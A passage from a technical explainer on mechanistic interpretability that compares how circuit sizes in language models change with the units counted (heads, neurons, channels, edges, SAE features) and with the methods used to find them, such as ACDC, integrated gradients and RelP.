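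Splitting the heads into channels also raises the fraction of units needed, so attribution is less concentrated here by both count and fraction. Before the split, 24 of 37,008 units (144 heads and 36,864 neurons) are needed, or 0.065%. After it, 53 of 46,080 are needed, or 0.115%. The number needed more than doubles, while the total grows by only about a quarter. Although there are 64 times as many channels as heads, the total grows this little because most of the units are neurons.

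Direct credit misses any unit that works only by changing what later units do. In the indirect-object circuit, the heads that detect the repeated name work this way, so a list of the top direct contributors could leave them out. The method also favours late layers, which write more directly to the output. On the baseline, the later half of the layers receives about twice as much credit as the earlier half, but removing the top 16 units from the later half changed 32% of predictions, compared with 29% for the earlier half.

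The figures of 53 and 24 also come only from predictions with a probability of at least 0.3. Less probable predictions need more units.

### Eight units for one prediction

Neither number measures how few units can produce the prediction. To find out, *Through the Looking Glass* first removes the top contributors until the predicted token changes, which takes a median of 13 neurons and channels. Removing up to 128 random units changes at most 5% of predictions. The direct scores overstate the effect of removing the top contributors. The token's logit falls by only 42–50% of the sum of the removed contributions because the remaining units partly compensate.

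The second test keeps a small set of units at the position where the model makes its prediction and sets every other neuron and channel there to zero. The search for such a set has three steps:

1. Start with the units whose removal changed the prediction.
2. Find a member that has lost its usual input, restore the earlier units that supplied it, and repeat until the model predicts the original token.
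3. Drop every member that the set can do without.

The search found a set of units that reproduced the token for 115 of 150 predictions, and the median set had 8 of the 46,080 units. These figures exclude the 12% of predictions that the model gets right with no units kept. Eight random units never reproduced the token, and the eight units with the highest direct credit did so only 7% of the time, so high scores are a poor guide to which small set will work. In the twelve outside models, the sets had between 2 and 16 units, and the largest models had sets towards the lower end.

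Eight is only an upper bound, and the sets aren't unique. Searches from two different starting points found sets with no units in common about a fifth of the time. Oskin also tried replacing the zeros with a fixed linear map's estimate of each layer's normal output, which made little difference. A simpler search on other predictions found a median of 18 units with these estimates and 16 with zeros.

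Comparing these 8 units with the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit doesn't show that smaller parts give smaller circuits. Wang and colleagues explained a behaviour across many sentences and all the positions in them, whereas each of Oskin's sets covers one prediction at one position, while the rest of the sequence runs normally. A set also passes as long as the right token remains the top prediction. Oskin's paper gives no sufficient sets made of whole heads, so it compares heads and channels only by the credit they receive.

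The paper is not quite consistent about how direct credit limits these sets. According to its limitations section, a unit that acts only through other units can't enter them. But the search is designed to restore such units, and one of the paper's examples depends on a channel in layer 1 that feeds a neuron in layer 10, which feeds another in layer 11. Indirect units can evidently enter the sets, though the search may miss some.

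### The same task with coarse and fine circuits

Seth and colleagues tested circuits in Llama-3.2-1B on indirect object identification, using either coarse units (attention heads and MLP blocks) or fine units (MLP neurons and parts of each head's output). They kept the top 70% of units in each case. The table shows the results for plain gradients and integrated gradients.

| Units | Scoring method | Patching | Ablation | Units kept |
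|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | plain gradients | 0.958 | 0.215 | 371 of 528 |
| Heads and blocks | integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.346 | 371 of 528 |
| Smaller parts | plain gradients | 0.893 | −0.350 | 825,754 of 1,179,648 |
| Smaller parts | integrated gradients | 1.000 | 0.241 | 825,754 of 1,179,648 |

The negative value means the isolated circuit did worse than the intact model does on the altered prompt. The circuit's logit difference between the right and wrong names was −0.57, so it gave the wrong name a higher logit, while the intact model's difference was 1.69.

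A fine circuit nearly as good as the coarse one exists, but the scoring methods failed to find it. A circuit of whole heads and blocks is also a circuit of all their parts. If the coarse circuit contains ten blocks or fewer, all of its parts fit into the 825,754 places. Even if it contains all 16 blocks, only about 16 of its 355 heads would have to be removed to make the rest fit. The lower ablation scores of the finer circuits therefore don't show that the task needs more of the network when it is measured in small parts.

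Errors in the scores are one likely reason. A head's gradient score is the sum of its parts' scores, and independent errors partly cancel in a sum. Suppose each of $n$ parts has a true score $s$ and a typical error $e$. The head then has

$$\text{relative error} = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,e}{n\,s} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\cdot\frac{e}{s}$$

With 64 parts, the relative error for the head is an eighth of that for a single part, but this advantage disappears if the errors all have the same sign. Many small units also score close to the cutoff, where a slight error can swap one for another. A small bias can add up when the test sets about 354,000 units to zero at once. Integrated gradients reduce the error, which is consistent with the much larger gain for the small parts. Seth and colleagues give a similar explanation, that gradients taken at a single point are noisiest for fine units, but they report only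 one seed and did not measure the errors of individual scores.

The unit counts may explain why this seems to conflict with Zhang and Wang's finding that first-order scores are already nearly linear for MLP neurons. The model's 131,072 MLP neurons make up only 11% of the fine units. The other 1,048,576 units come to 2,048 for each of its 512 heads. That number matches the width of the residual stream, whereas each head has only 64 channels. So although Seth and colleagues describe these units as channels, they seem to have scored the output coordinates of each head. Those axes are arbitrary, and splitting a head along them can spread a single channel's effect over 2,048 numbers.

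Keeping 70% of the units is also a weak test of sparsity. Both levels reached a perfect patching score with integrated gradients, so the minimum could be 20 heads and blocks or 370. A random 70% can also score well. For Gemma-2-2B, the circuit of heads and blocks scored only 1.2 times as high as a random one of the same size, though for Llama-3.2-1B the ratio was 7.2. In another demonstration by Seth and colleagues, a GPT-2 small circuit of 46 heads and blocks still scored 0.97 with patching, but with ablation it scored only 0.33, compared with 0.70 for the circuit that kept 70%.

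### One block takes one place

Counting heads and blocks together treats an MLP block with thousands of neurons as one unit, the same as a single head. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined five models on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored heads and blocks with integrated gradients and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the units kept for at least half of the examples. MLP blocks made up 93.5% of these circuits in Gemma 2 2B and 98.5% in its instruction-tuned version.

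The percentages depend heavily on the number of places in the circuit. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a top-10% circuit has 24 places, and the blocks can fill almost all of them if they usually score higher than heads. Qwen3-4B has 1,152 heads and 36 blocks, so a top-10% circuit has 119 places, and many remain for heads even after nearly all the blocks are included. The table gives average counts per example for addition.

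| Model | Units kept | MLP blocks | Heads | Blocks as a share of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 10% | 23.7 | 0.3 | 99% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 20% | 25.8 | 21.2 | 55% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30% | 25.9 | 45.1 | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 35.1 | 83.8 | 30% |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 35.5 | 202.5 | 15% |
| Qwen3-4B | 30% | 35.6 | 321.4 | 10% |

In both models, almost every MLP block ranks above most attention heads, so a circuit that is 99% blocks and one that is 30% blocks can come from much the same ranking. The circuit sizes are also misleading, because each Gemma block has 9,216 neurons and the 10% circuit for addition therefore contains about 91% of the model's MLP neurons. It would help if papers reported the number of neurons and channels in a circuit as well as the number of heads and blocks.

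Size alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the ranking also changes with the scoring method. For indirect object identification in Gemma 2 2B, with the same units, heads made up 5% of the circuit under integrated gradients but 81% under RelP, which replaces nonlinear steps with linear ones. Whether this behaviour is attributed mainly to attention therefore depends on both the scoring method and the units.

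Large blocks also make circuits for different tasks look alike. If two circuits each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks, they share at least 22, or 85% of the blocks that appear in at least one of the circuits. Li and Subramani found average overlaps of 83% and 88% in the two Gemma models, and 45–49% in the Llama and Qwen models. Across all five models, ablating a task's own circuit of heads and blocks lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit.

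With individual MLP neurons as the units, that difference rose to 29.4 points, and circuits for unrelated tasks hardly overlapped. Splitting the blocks therefore revealed parts that matter to one task much more than to others. But the neurons in a circuit also varied from one example to the next. The task's circuit covered a median of 88.6% of each example's circuit for heads and blocks, but only 3.9% for neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, the average neuron circuit for a task had 2,242 neurons, under 1% of the total, although each example's circuit had about 24,000. Sparse autoencoder features gave similar results to neurons on these tests. A small count for one prediction, such as Oskin's eight units, can therefore be a poor estimate of how many units the whole task uses.

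Li and Subramani also checked whether ablating a circuit does more damage than ablating the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks, chosen at random from outside it. This check can't work as described for the Gemma models, because when a circuit contains more than half of the MLP blocks, too few remain outside it to make an equal set. The damage from ablating those circuits may therefore reflect the loss of most of the MLP blocks more than the importance of the particular blocks chosen.

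Splitting only the MLP blocks creates a different imbalance. The neuron circuits in this study contain no attention units, and ablating the circuit for indirect object identification left accuracy on that task unchanged. The neurons that matter may differ between sentences, or the task may depend on attention heads, as it does in GPT-2 small.

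## What changes when connections are counted instead of units?

A circuit of heads and MLP blocks shows which components matter, but not which connections between them matter. A head in layer 2 adds its output to the residual stream, where every later component can read it, even if only one uses it. Scoring each connection, or edge, separately can identify the component that does. It also means scoring many more candidates, since GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks but 32,491 edges.

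### How 156 components make 32,491 edges

An edge runs from each component to every component that can read its output. A head reads the residual stream separately for its queries, keys and values, so each of these inputs has its own edges. The queries and keys set how much weight each position gets, and the values are the vectors that the head sums using those weights. The graph also includes the token embedding as a source and the output logits as a destination.

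Number the layers $\ell$ from 0 to 11. Each input of a head in layer $\ell$ can read the token embedding and the 13 components of every earlier layer, which makes $1+13\ell$ edges. An MLP block can also read the 12 heads in its own layer, which makes $13+13\ell$. With 12 heads per layer and three inputs per head, the total is

$$\underbrace{36\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(1+13\ell)}_{\text{into heads: } 31{,}320} + \underbrace{\sum_{\ell=0}^{11}(13+13\ell)}_{\text{into blocks: } 1{,}014} + \underbrace{157}_{\text{into the output}} = 32{,}491$$

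The total number of edges depends on how the graph is defined. Pythia-160M also has 12 layers with 12 heads and one block each, but its graph in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) has only 11,467 edges. That number fits a graph where each head has a single input and no edges run from heads to the block in the same layer, since Pythia runs the heads and the block in parallel. A circuit of 1,000 edges would be 3.1% of the first graph and 8.7% of Pythia's.

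A tiny fraction of the edges can still involve the whole model. In GPT-2 small, twelve chains that share no heads can run from the token embedding to the output, each passing through one head in every layer. Each chain has 13 edges, so together they have 156. Inserting the 12 MLP blocks into one of the chains adds 12 more. These 168 edges are 0.5% of the graph's edges, yet they place every head and MLP block on a route from input to output.

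Percentages of edges are also smaller than percentages of units because an edge remains only if both components it connects remain. Keeping a random tenth of the heads and blocks leaves only about a hundredth of the edges.

### What ACDC keeps

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy et al., 2023) introduced ACDC, an early automatic method for finding edge circuits. ACDC starts with the full graph and tests one edge at a time, replacing the edge's value with the value from an altered prompt. If the model's output changes by less than a threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a range of years with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%.

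Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on five Pythia models with a copying task. Each prompt contains random words, then repeats the first five, and the model has to predict the word that originally followed them. The table gives the share of edges ACDC kept, averaged over 15 circuits per model, and the approximate number of edges this represents.

| Model | Edges in the graph | Share kept | Edges kept |
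|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 30.9% | 410 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.3% | 1,410 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.4% | 3,550 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.1% | 910 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.8% | 2,260 |

From the 70M model to the 410M model, the share of the graph's edges that are in the circuits falls to a seventh, while the number of edges in the circuits grows almost ninefold. Pythia-1B has more parameters than Pythia-410M but fewer layers and heads, so its graph is much smaller. Its circuits contain twice the share of edges that Pythia-410M's do, but only about a quarter as many edges.

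These sizes also depend on the threshold. In Pythia-410M, the threshold was a KL divergence of 0.00025, but the KL divergence between the output distributions of the full model and the circuit used to choose the threshold was 0.29, because tens of thousands of small changes add up. Moving to the next threshold up or down changed the circuits' sizes by a factor of two to three.

### One scale for heads, edges and coordinates

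To compare circuits made of different units, one needs a common measure of size. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the paper that introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, count a component as all of its outgoing edges and a part of a component as the same fraction of those edges. The weighted edge count of a circuit $C$ is

$$|C| = \sum_{(u,v)\in C} \frac{|N_u \cap N_C|}{|N_u|}$$

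where the sum runs over the edges in the circuit, $N_u$ is the set of coordinates in the output of component $u$, and $N_C$ is the set of coordinates that the circuit keeps. Mueller and colleagues call these output coordinates neurons. If a head has 100 outgoing edges and the circuit keeps half of its coordinates, the head adds 50 to the count. Dividing by the number of edges in the whole graph gives the circuit's size as a fraction $k$.

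The benchmark then measures faithfulness $f$ at ten sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges, giving everything outside the circuit its value on an altered prompt. Two areas summarize the curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher for circuits that perform the task well, while the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is lower for circuits that behave like the full model. If a circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer, its faithfulness may rise to 1.2, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD.

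A CMD score corresponds roughly to a circuit size. If faithfulness jumped from 0 to 1 as soon as the circuit had 3% of the edges, CMD would be 0.03. The table shows CMD for some of the benchmark's models and tasks, with circuits found by plain attribution patching or by integrated gradients (IG).

| Model and task | Edges, plain | Edges, IG | Heads and blocks, plain | Heads and blocks, IG | Random edges |
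|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, indirect object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.74 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2 2B, multiple choice | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, easy science questions | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

Edge circuits score much higher in every comparison, but part of the gap is due to how size is counted. A circuit of whole components is also an edge circuit with the same weighted count, so at any given size the best edge circuit is at least as faithful as the best component circuit. Mueller and colleagues likewise attribute the poor scores of component circuits to the many edges that each component adds to the count.

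The number of edges a component adds to a circuit depends heavily on its depth. In the graph of 32,491 edges, a head in the first layer has 409 outgoing edges, because all the later layers can read it. A head in the last layer has 2, one to the MLP block in its layer and one to the output. A circuit limited to 1% of the edges can hold only 324, too few to include any single head or block from the first three layers. Small component circuits therefore have to leave out the early layers, however important those layers are.

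Many of the edges that count towards the size also have no effect, because they lead into components outside the circuit whose values are fixed. If a circuit keeps a random tenth of the heads and blocks, the conversion counts about 10% of all edges, but only about 1% join two components in the circuit. Counting only the edges between components in the circuit would make component circuits look much smaller without changing their faithfulness.

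The conversion works in the opposite direction for coordinates. Splitting a head into 768 output coordinates leaves its total edge count unchanged, so the smallest circuit of coordinates never has a higher edge count than the smallest circuit of heads. Finer units have the same advantage whenever researchers report a fraction. The edge count also depends on the choice of axes. If all the useful information from a first-layer head lay along a single output coordinate, the count would be 409/768, or about half an edge. Rotating the residual stream could spread the same information over all 768 coordinates and raise the count to 409 edges without changing the model's behaviour.

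The linear axis also gives little weight to small circuits. Sizes from 50% to 100% of the edges take up half of the axis, and sizes below 1% take up a hundredth of it. Two methods that find equally good large circuits can therefore have almost the same CMD, even if one needs 50 edges to reach high faithfulness and the other needs 300.

Exact edge scores don't guarantee a good circuit either. On indirect object identification in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, measuring the true effect of every edge gave a CMD of 0.49, while integrated gradients gave 0.01 to 0.02. Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples because it is so slow, which may explain some of the difference. The exact method also patches edges one at a time, so it misses interactions between edges, just as single-unit scores miss interactions between units.

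### Testing a circuit with more edges than it has

How informative a list of edges is depends on the test it passes. Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two tests. Edge-level evaluation keeps the selected edges and replaces the values that all other edges carry. Source-level evaluation is more permissive because it keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. They report that most circuit studies have used source-level evaluation.

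The twelve chains in GPT-2 small contain 168 edges, but every component is the source of at least one of them. A source-level test would therefore keep all 32,491 edges and run the intact model, so the circuit would get a perfect score even if someone had drawn the chains at random.

In the Pythia experiments, source-level evaluation raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A gap that large requires an edge-level accuracy of 15% or less. In models of 160M parameters or more, the complete ACDC circuits did much better, keeping at least 80% of the full model's accuracy on the kind of prompt used to find them. The largest gaps must therefore come from partial circuits.

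One such partial circuit contains only the edges that ACDC selected in all five versions of the task, which differed in word frequency. In the edge-level test, it recovered from 71.4% of the complete circuit's accuracy in the smallest model down to 13.7% in the largest. But it included 48–91% of the components in the circuits, so a source-level test would restore all the outgoing edges of many important heads.

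Edge-level tests also show that other selections of edges would work. Two ACDC runs with different samples of words from the same frequency range produced circuits that shared 79.5% of their combined edges in Pythia-70M, but only 38.5% in Pythia-1.4B. The edges that differed had little to do with the words. When edges found for only one frequency range were added to the core, they helped on other ranges almost as much as on their own (97% as much in Pythia-1.4B). Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that ACDC picks one of many interchangeable circuits. The 2,260 edges in an average Pythia-1.4B circuit are therefore enough for most of the task, but many have substitutes.

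The search procedure also affects circuit size. With the same number of edges as ACDC, integrated gradients recovered 2–15% of the full model's accuracy in models above 160M parameters, compared with 79–99% for ACDC. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that ranking edges separately can select edges that don't connect to each other, and an edge into a head has no effect if the circuit has no edge out of it. Integrated gradients scores very well on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but that benchmark gives most of its weight to circuits far larger than these, in which missing links are less likely. It also measures logit differences, which can partly recover before the model ranks the right answer first.

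### How the faithfulness target changes the size

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows how much a comparison of circuit sizes can depend on the required faithfulness. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small on a billion tokens in two ways. The standard model trained on ordinary text. For the robust model, half of the loss came from text whose token embeddings an adversarial attack had shifted slightly to make prediction harder. Both models still got more than 99% of the indirect-object prompts right.

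Elimadi then ranked all 32,491 edges with integrated gradients and kept more and more of them until the circuit reached each target.

| Faithfulness target | Standard model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 edges | 1,000 edges |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

With a target of 70%, the standard model seems to have the smaller circuit. At 85% the two circuits are the same size, and at 95% the standard model needs eight times as many edges, about half of its graph compared with 6% for the robust model. Elimadi doesn't regard a subgraph below 85% as a circuit, because it reproduces the behaviour too poorly.

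The exact ratios are less reliable than the direction. Elimadi tested only 16 sizes, which roughly double at each step, so a circuit reported as needing 4,000 edges may need anywhere from just over 2,000 to 4,000. The standard model's faithfulness was 0.89 with 2,000 edges and 0.90 with 4,000, so a target of 89% would have halved its circuit. The robust model's faithfulness also fluctuates, from 0.97 with 2,000 edges to 0.92 with 4,000 and 0.98 with 8,000. If the circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 edges, and its eightfold advantage would shrink to twofold.

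Robust models again needed fewer edges at high targets. All four that passed Elimadi's checks needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges to reach 90% and 2,000 to reach 95%. With a different training corpus, the standard model needed 4,000 and 8,000 edges for these targets, while the robust model needed 1,000 and 2,000. But there is only one standard model for each corpus, and the models were equally competent on only one task, indirect object identification.

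Summarizing the whole curve as one number doesn't avoid the problem, because the number depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Elimadi uses a logarithmic axis, on which the step from 1 edge to 2 counts as much as the step from 8,000 to 16,000. The area under the curve is then 0.87 for the standard model and 0.60 for the robust one, out of a maximum of about 10.4. On a linear axis like the benchmark's, the same faithfulness values give 0.94 for the standard model and 0.96 for the robust one. The ranking reverses because the standard model does better with a few hundred edges and the robust model does better with thousands.

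For the same two models, Elimadi trained SAEs on the residual stream before block 8 and counted the features that held 90% of the absolute attribution for the task. The robust model needed 276 features, about a fifth fewer than the standard model's 343. As a share of the features active on the prompts, however, the robust model needed slightly more, 23.1% against 21.3%. Neither comparison would have let us predict that the two models' circuits would be the same size at 85% faithfulness but differ eightfold at 95%.

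All the edge counts in the table are upper bounds. When Elimadi required every circuit to stay connected, the area for integrated gradients rose by 0.81, which is about equal to the standard model's original area. Better searches could therefore shrink the circuits considerably, possibly by different factors in the two models.

### Edges between neurons

Splitting components into smaller units greatly increases the number of possible connections between them. In their experiments on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues therefore considered only the connections between the 1,000 neurons with the highest attribution scores.

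They score an edge by how much of the final output passes through it. Let $c_{s\to t}$ be the part of neuron $t$'s activation $a_t$ that comes from neuron $s$. The attribution flow is

$$\text{Flow}_{s\to t} = \frac{c_{s\to t}}{a_t}\times \text{score}(t)$$

If $t$ has an activation of 2 and an attribution score of 0.8, and $s$ contributes 0.5 to that activation, the flow from $s$ to $t$ is a quarter of 0.8, or 0.2. Dividing by $a_t$ makes edges into different neurons comparable.

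The part that comes from $s$ can include only its direct effect on $t$ or also its effect through neurons in the layers between. Suppose $s$ influences $t$ only by activating a third neuron. The total effect would give the edge from $s$ to $t$ a high score, although the two edges through the third neuron already account for that influence. Arora and colleagues tried both versions, as well as integrated gradients. Direct effects with the linearised gradients of RelP gave the best circuits, which reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges.

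Arora and colleagues describe these 100,000 edges as 10% of the candidates, but they also give the number of candidates as up to 500,000 per example, which would make it 20%. The limit of 500,000 fits the set-up, because a thousand neurons form 499,500 pairs and an edge can run only from an earlier layer to a later one. Pairs within the same layer have no edge, so the true number of candidates is lower. The 10% would be right if they counted each pair in both directions, giving about a million candidates, or if the circuit had 50,000 edges and they rounded this up. If the count of 100,000 is accurate, the circuit contains at least a fifth of the possible edges, an average of 100 incoming edges per neuron.

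The test of these circuits may also be closer to a source-level test than to an edge-level one. Arora and colleagues define ablation as setting neurons to their average values, with no step that blocks a single edge. Pruning removes a neuron only once it has lost all its incoming or all its outgoing edges. If the edge experiment follows this definition, a neuron with one remaining edge in each direction keeps all its real connections during the test. The 80% would then apply to the surviving neurons, and we wouldn't know whether the 100,000 edges are enough by themselves. The experiment still shows that flow scores are useful for choosing neurons, but its edge count isn't comparable with the counts from ACDC.

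### Training a model to have few connections

All of these methods look for a small circuit inside a model in which almost everything connects to everything else. A neuron in GPT-2 small reads all 768 coordinates of the residual stream and writes to all 768, so it has 1,536 connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained models with a similar architecture but forced most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few dozen connections.

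Zero weights also make the coordinates of the residual stream more meaningful. Rotating the stream is harmless in an ordinary transformer, but in a sparse one it would turn zero weights into small non-zero numbers and break the limit on connections. The axes are therefore not arbitrary, and Gao and colleagues found circuits in which single residual coordinates, as well as neurons, corresponded to natural concepts.

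To get a circuit for a task, they prune the model and set each removed unit to its average over the pretraining data. This is a harder test than the one in the agreement experiments, which used the average over the task's own prompts, because the circuit also has to supply what those prompts have in common.

Gao and colleagues report that circuits in their weight-sparse models are roughly 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. Matching the loss matters because a weaker model might have simpler circuits only because it computes less. They also found that, for a model of a given size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but lowers performance, and that larger models improve this trade-off. A small circuit in a sparse model is weak evidence about ordinary transformers, because training has changed the computation itself and not only the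 units used to describe it. Gao and colleagues have preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an existing dense model, but their main aim is to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size.

Even in a sparse model, pruning can make a circuit look smaller than the computation it represents. According to a reader's comment on the LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, this can happen in a large graph when the ablated units are important but cancel each other out. Suppose five units contribute +4, +3, −3, −4 and +2 to a metric, for a total of 2. Keeping only the last unit also gives 2, so this one-unit circuit has a faithfulness of 1. Ablating it leaves 0, so its completeness is 0, also a perfect score. But ablating only the +4 unit would lower the metric from 2 to −2. The commenter recommends ablating units at random instead of all at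 once, which would break up such cancellations, and suspects that the same problem affects recent work on neuron circuits, but has not checked.

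## Do sparse autoencoder features need fewer units than neurons?

Results differ on whether circuits need fewer sparse autoencoder (SAE) features than neurons. Marks and colleagues needed at least 15 times as many neurons as features to reproduce half of a small model's performance on subject-verb agreement. However, they used output coordinates as neurons, and in larger models that choice alone makes circuits about 100 times as large. Arora and colleagues studied the same task in a larger model and found circuits of about the same size with both kinds of unit. On other tasks, Li and Subramani ended up with ten times as many neurons as features, but their rule for choosing units can account for the whole gap.

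### Features against output coordinates

Marks and colleagues tested Pythia-70M on four kinds of sentence. In the simplest, the verb directly follows its subject ("The parents ..."). The other three put the subject inside a relative clause, or separate it from its verb with a relative clause or a phrase such as "near the cars". Marks and colleagues took candidate units from the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each layer. Each of these vectors has 512 coordinates, and its sparse autoencoder has 32,768 features. They ran the same method first with the features as units and then with the coordinates.

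On held-out sentences, fewer than 100 feature nodes explained most of the model's performance, while it took around 1,500 coordinates to explain half. Ablating a few features eliminated the model's performance, but it took hundreds of coordinates to do the same. Marks and colleagues warn that the feature circuits also contain error nodes, which can't be fairly compared with single coordinates because each error node holds a whole vector.

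We would expect a gap of this kind from geometry alone. Suppose the model marks plural subjects with one direction in a 512-dimensional vector, the direction's entries look like random draws from a bell curve centered at zero, and later layers read along the same direction. Each coordinate's share of the effect is then proportional to the square of its entry, $v_i^2$. Half of the effect comes from the 12% of entries that are more than about 1.54 standard deviations from zero, or about 64 coordinates, whereas a single feature along the direction carries the whole effect. In a vector with 4,096 coordinates, the width of Llama 3.1 8B, about 500 coordinates carry half of the effect.

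A single neuron inside an MLP could produce this signal, because the down projection writes the neuron's activation to every coordinate of the MLP's output. The comparison in Pythia-70M therefore shows that fewer units are needed with features than with the coordinates of the model's output vectors, but it doesn't measure how many neurons the model used.

### Why the axes inside the MLP matter

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement task with Llama 3.1 8B. They scored units with integrated gradients on 300 pairs of prompts, built circuits from the top-scoring units and tested the circuits on 40 other pairs. Each circuit contained one kind of unit, chosen from coordinates of the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream, SAE features at the same three sites, and MLP neurons. The SAE features came from Llama Scope, a public collection of dictionaries, with eight times as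 many features as coordinates.

At similar faithfulness, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates. A smaller pool of candidates can't explain this, because Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons per token position and only 131,072 MLP output coordinates.

Arora and colleagues suggest that neurons do better because the MLP's nonlinearity acts on each one separately. For example, if two neurons have inputs of 3 and −3 and the nonlinearity sets negative values to zero, the outputs are (3, 0). Rotating the inputs by 45 degrees, applying the same nonlinearity and rotating back gives (3, −3) instead, so the rotation changes the function. Training can therefore make a single neuron respond to plural subjects and stay near zero otherwise. It has no comparable way to switch off a single coordinate of the MLP's output, which sums contributions from all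 14,336 neurons in the layer.

The attribution scores fit this explanation. Neuron scores had a wider spread and more outliers than scores for other coordinates, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the effect. The top neurons also came from many layers, while the top MLP output coordinates came mostly from the last two. A more direct test would rotate the neuron activations at random and look for circuits along the new axes. Comparing neurons with MLP output coordinates comes close to this test, but the down projection also reduces the number of dimensions from 14,336 to 4,096.

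Arora and colleagues examined a circuit of 500 nodes for sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars" and found that some of its neurons have recognisable roles. Neuron 4140 in layer 17 activates positively on plural nouns in several languages, and it enters the circuit at both "secretaries" and "near". Because the same neuron can appear more than once, the circuit has fewer distinct neurons than nodes. At "cars", just before the verb, the highest-scoring neurons are in the last few layers and distinguish singular from plural verbs and pronouns. The highest score is 0.516 and the fifth highest is 0.252, so no single neuron dominates.

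### How RelP scores a unit

With integrated gradients, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than features. Arora and colleagues closed this gap with RelP, short for relevance patching, which works in four steps:

1. Run the model normally on the prompt and store its activations.
2. Treat three quantities as constants at their stored values: the divisor in each normalization step, the attention weights, and the fraction of its input that each activation function lets through.
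3. Where two signals multiply inside an MLP, halve the gradient through each of them.
4. Run one backward pass through this simplified model, and multiply each unit's gradient by the change in its activation between the two prompts.

The second and third steps matter most for the neurons of recent models, which multiply two numbers computed from the residual stream. If $u$ and $v$ are these numbers, the activation in Llama is

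$$h = u \cdot \text{sigmoid}(u) \cdot v$$

With $u = 2$ and $v = 3$, the sigmoid is 0.88 and $h$ is 5.28. Multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient gives 6.54 for $u$ and 5.28 for $v$, or 11.8 in total, more than twice the activation they should add up to. RelP freezes the sigmoid at 0.88, which makes both scores 5.28, and then halves them to 2.64 so that they add up to exactly $h$.

Halving works for any input. With the sigmoid frozen, doubling the residual stream vector $x$ doubles both $u$ and $v$ and so quadruples $h$. For a function that grows with the square of its input, Euler's theorem gives

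$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = 2h$$

Arora and colleagues prove that with the halving, the scores of a layer's inputs add up to the layer's output. Without it, credit would double each time a path went through an MLP.

Freezing also helps where the activation function is flat. The function $u \cdot \text{sigmoid}(u)$ has a slope of zero near $u = -1.28$, so an ordinary gradient there assigns no attribution to anything that acts through $u$. RelP instead uses the frozen sigmoid value, 0.22, as the slope. But freezing the attention weights misses any unit that works by changing where a head attends, such as the heads that detect the repeated name in the indirect-object circuit.

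The proof of conservation applies when the scores measure each activation from zero. The main experiment used differences between two prompts, where halving can understate an input's effect. Suppose $u$ stays at 2 while $v$ is 3 on one prompt and 2 on the other. The neuron's activation changes by 1.76, but RelP attributes only 0.88 to $v$. The same understatement occurs at each further MLP on a path, so the scores are biased towards units whose effects pass through few later MLPs.

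Despite this, RelP found better circuits in almost all comparisons. Circuits of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. RelP improved the circuits of MLP output coordinates and slightly improved those of SAE features on MLP outputs, but it did not improve those of residual-stream features. It needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients used ten. Arora and colleagues tested every circuit in the original model, so the simplifications affected only which units were chosen. They conclude that MLP neurons are "as sparse a feature basis as SAEs".

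It is less clear why RelP did better. *RelP* (2025), which introduced the method, compared its scores with true patching effects on 100 indirect-object prompts in eight models. The scores were closer to the true effects than those from plain attribution patching, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. But integrated gradients already approach the exact effect of patching a single unit. Arora and colleagues suggest sampling error as an explanation, since they averaged the gradients over only ten points.

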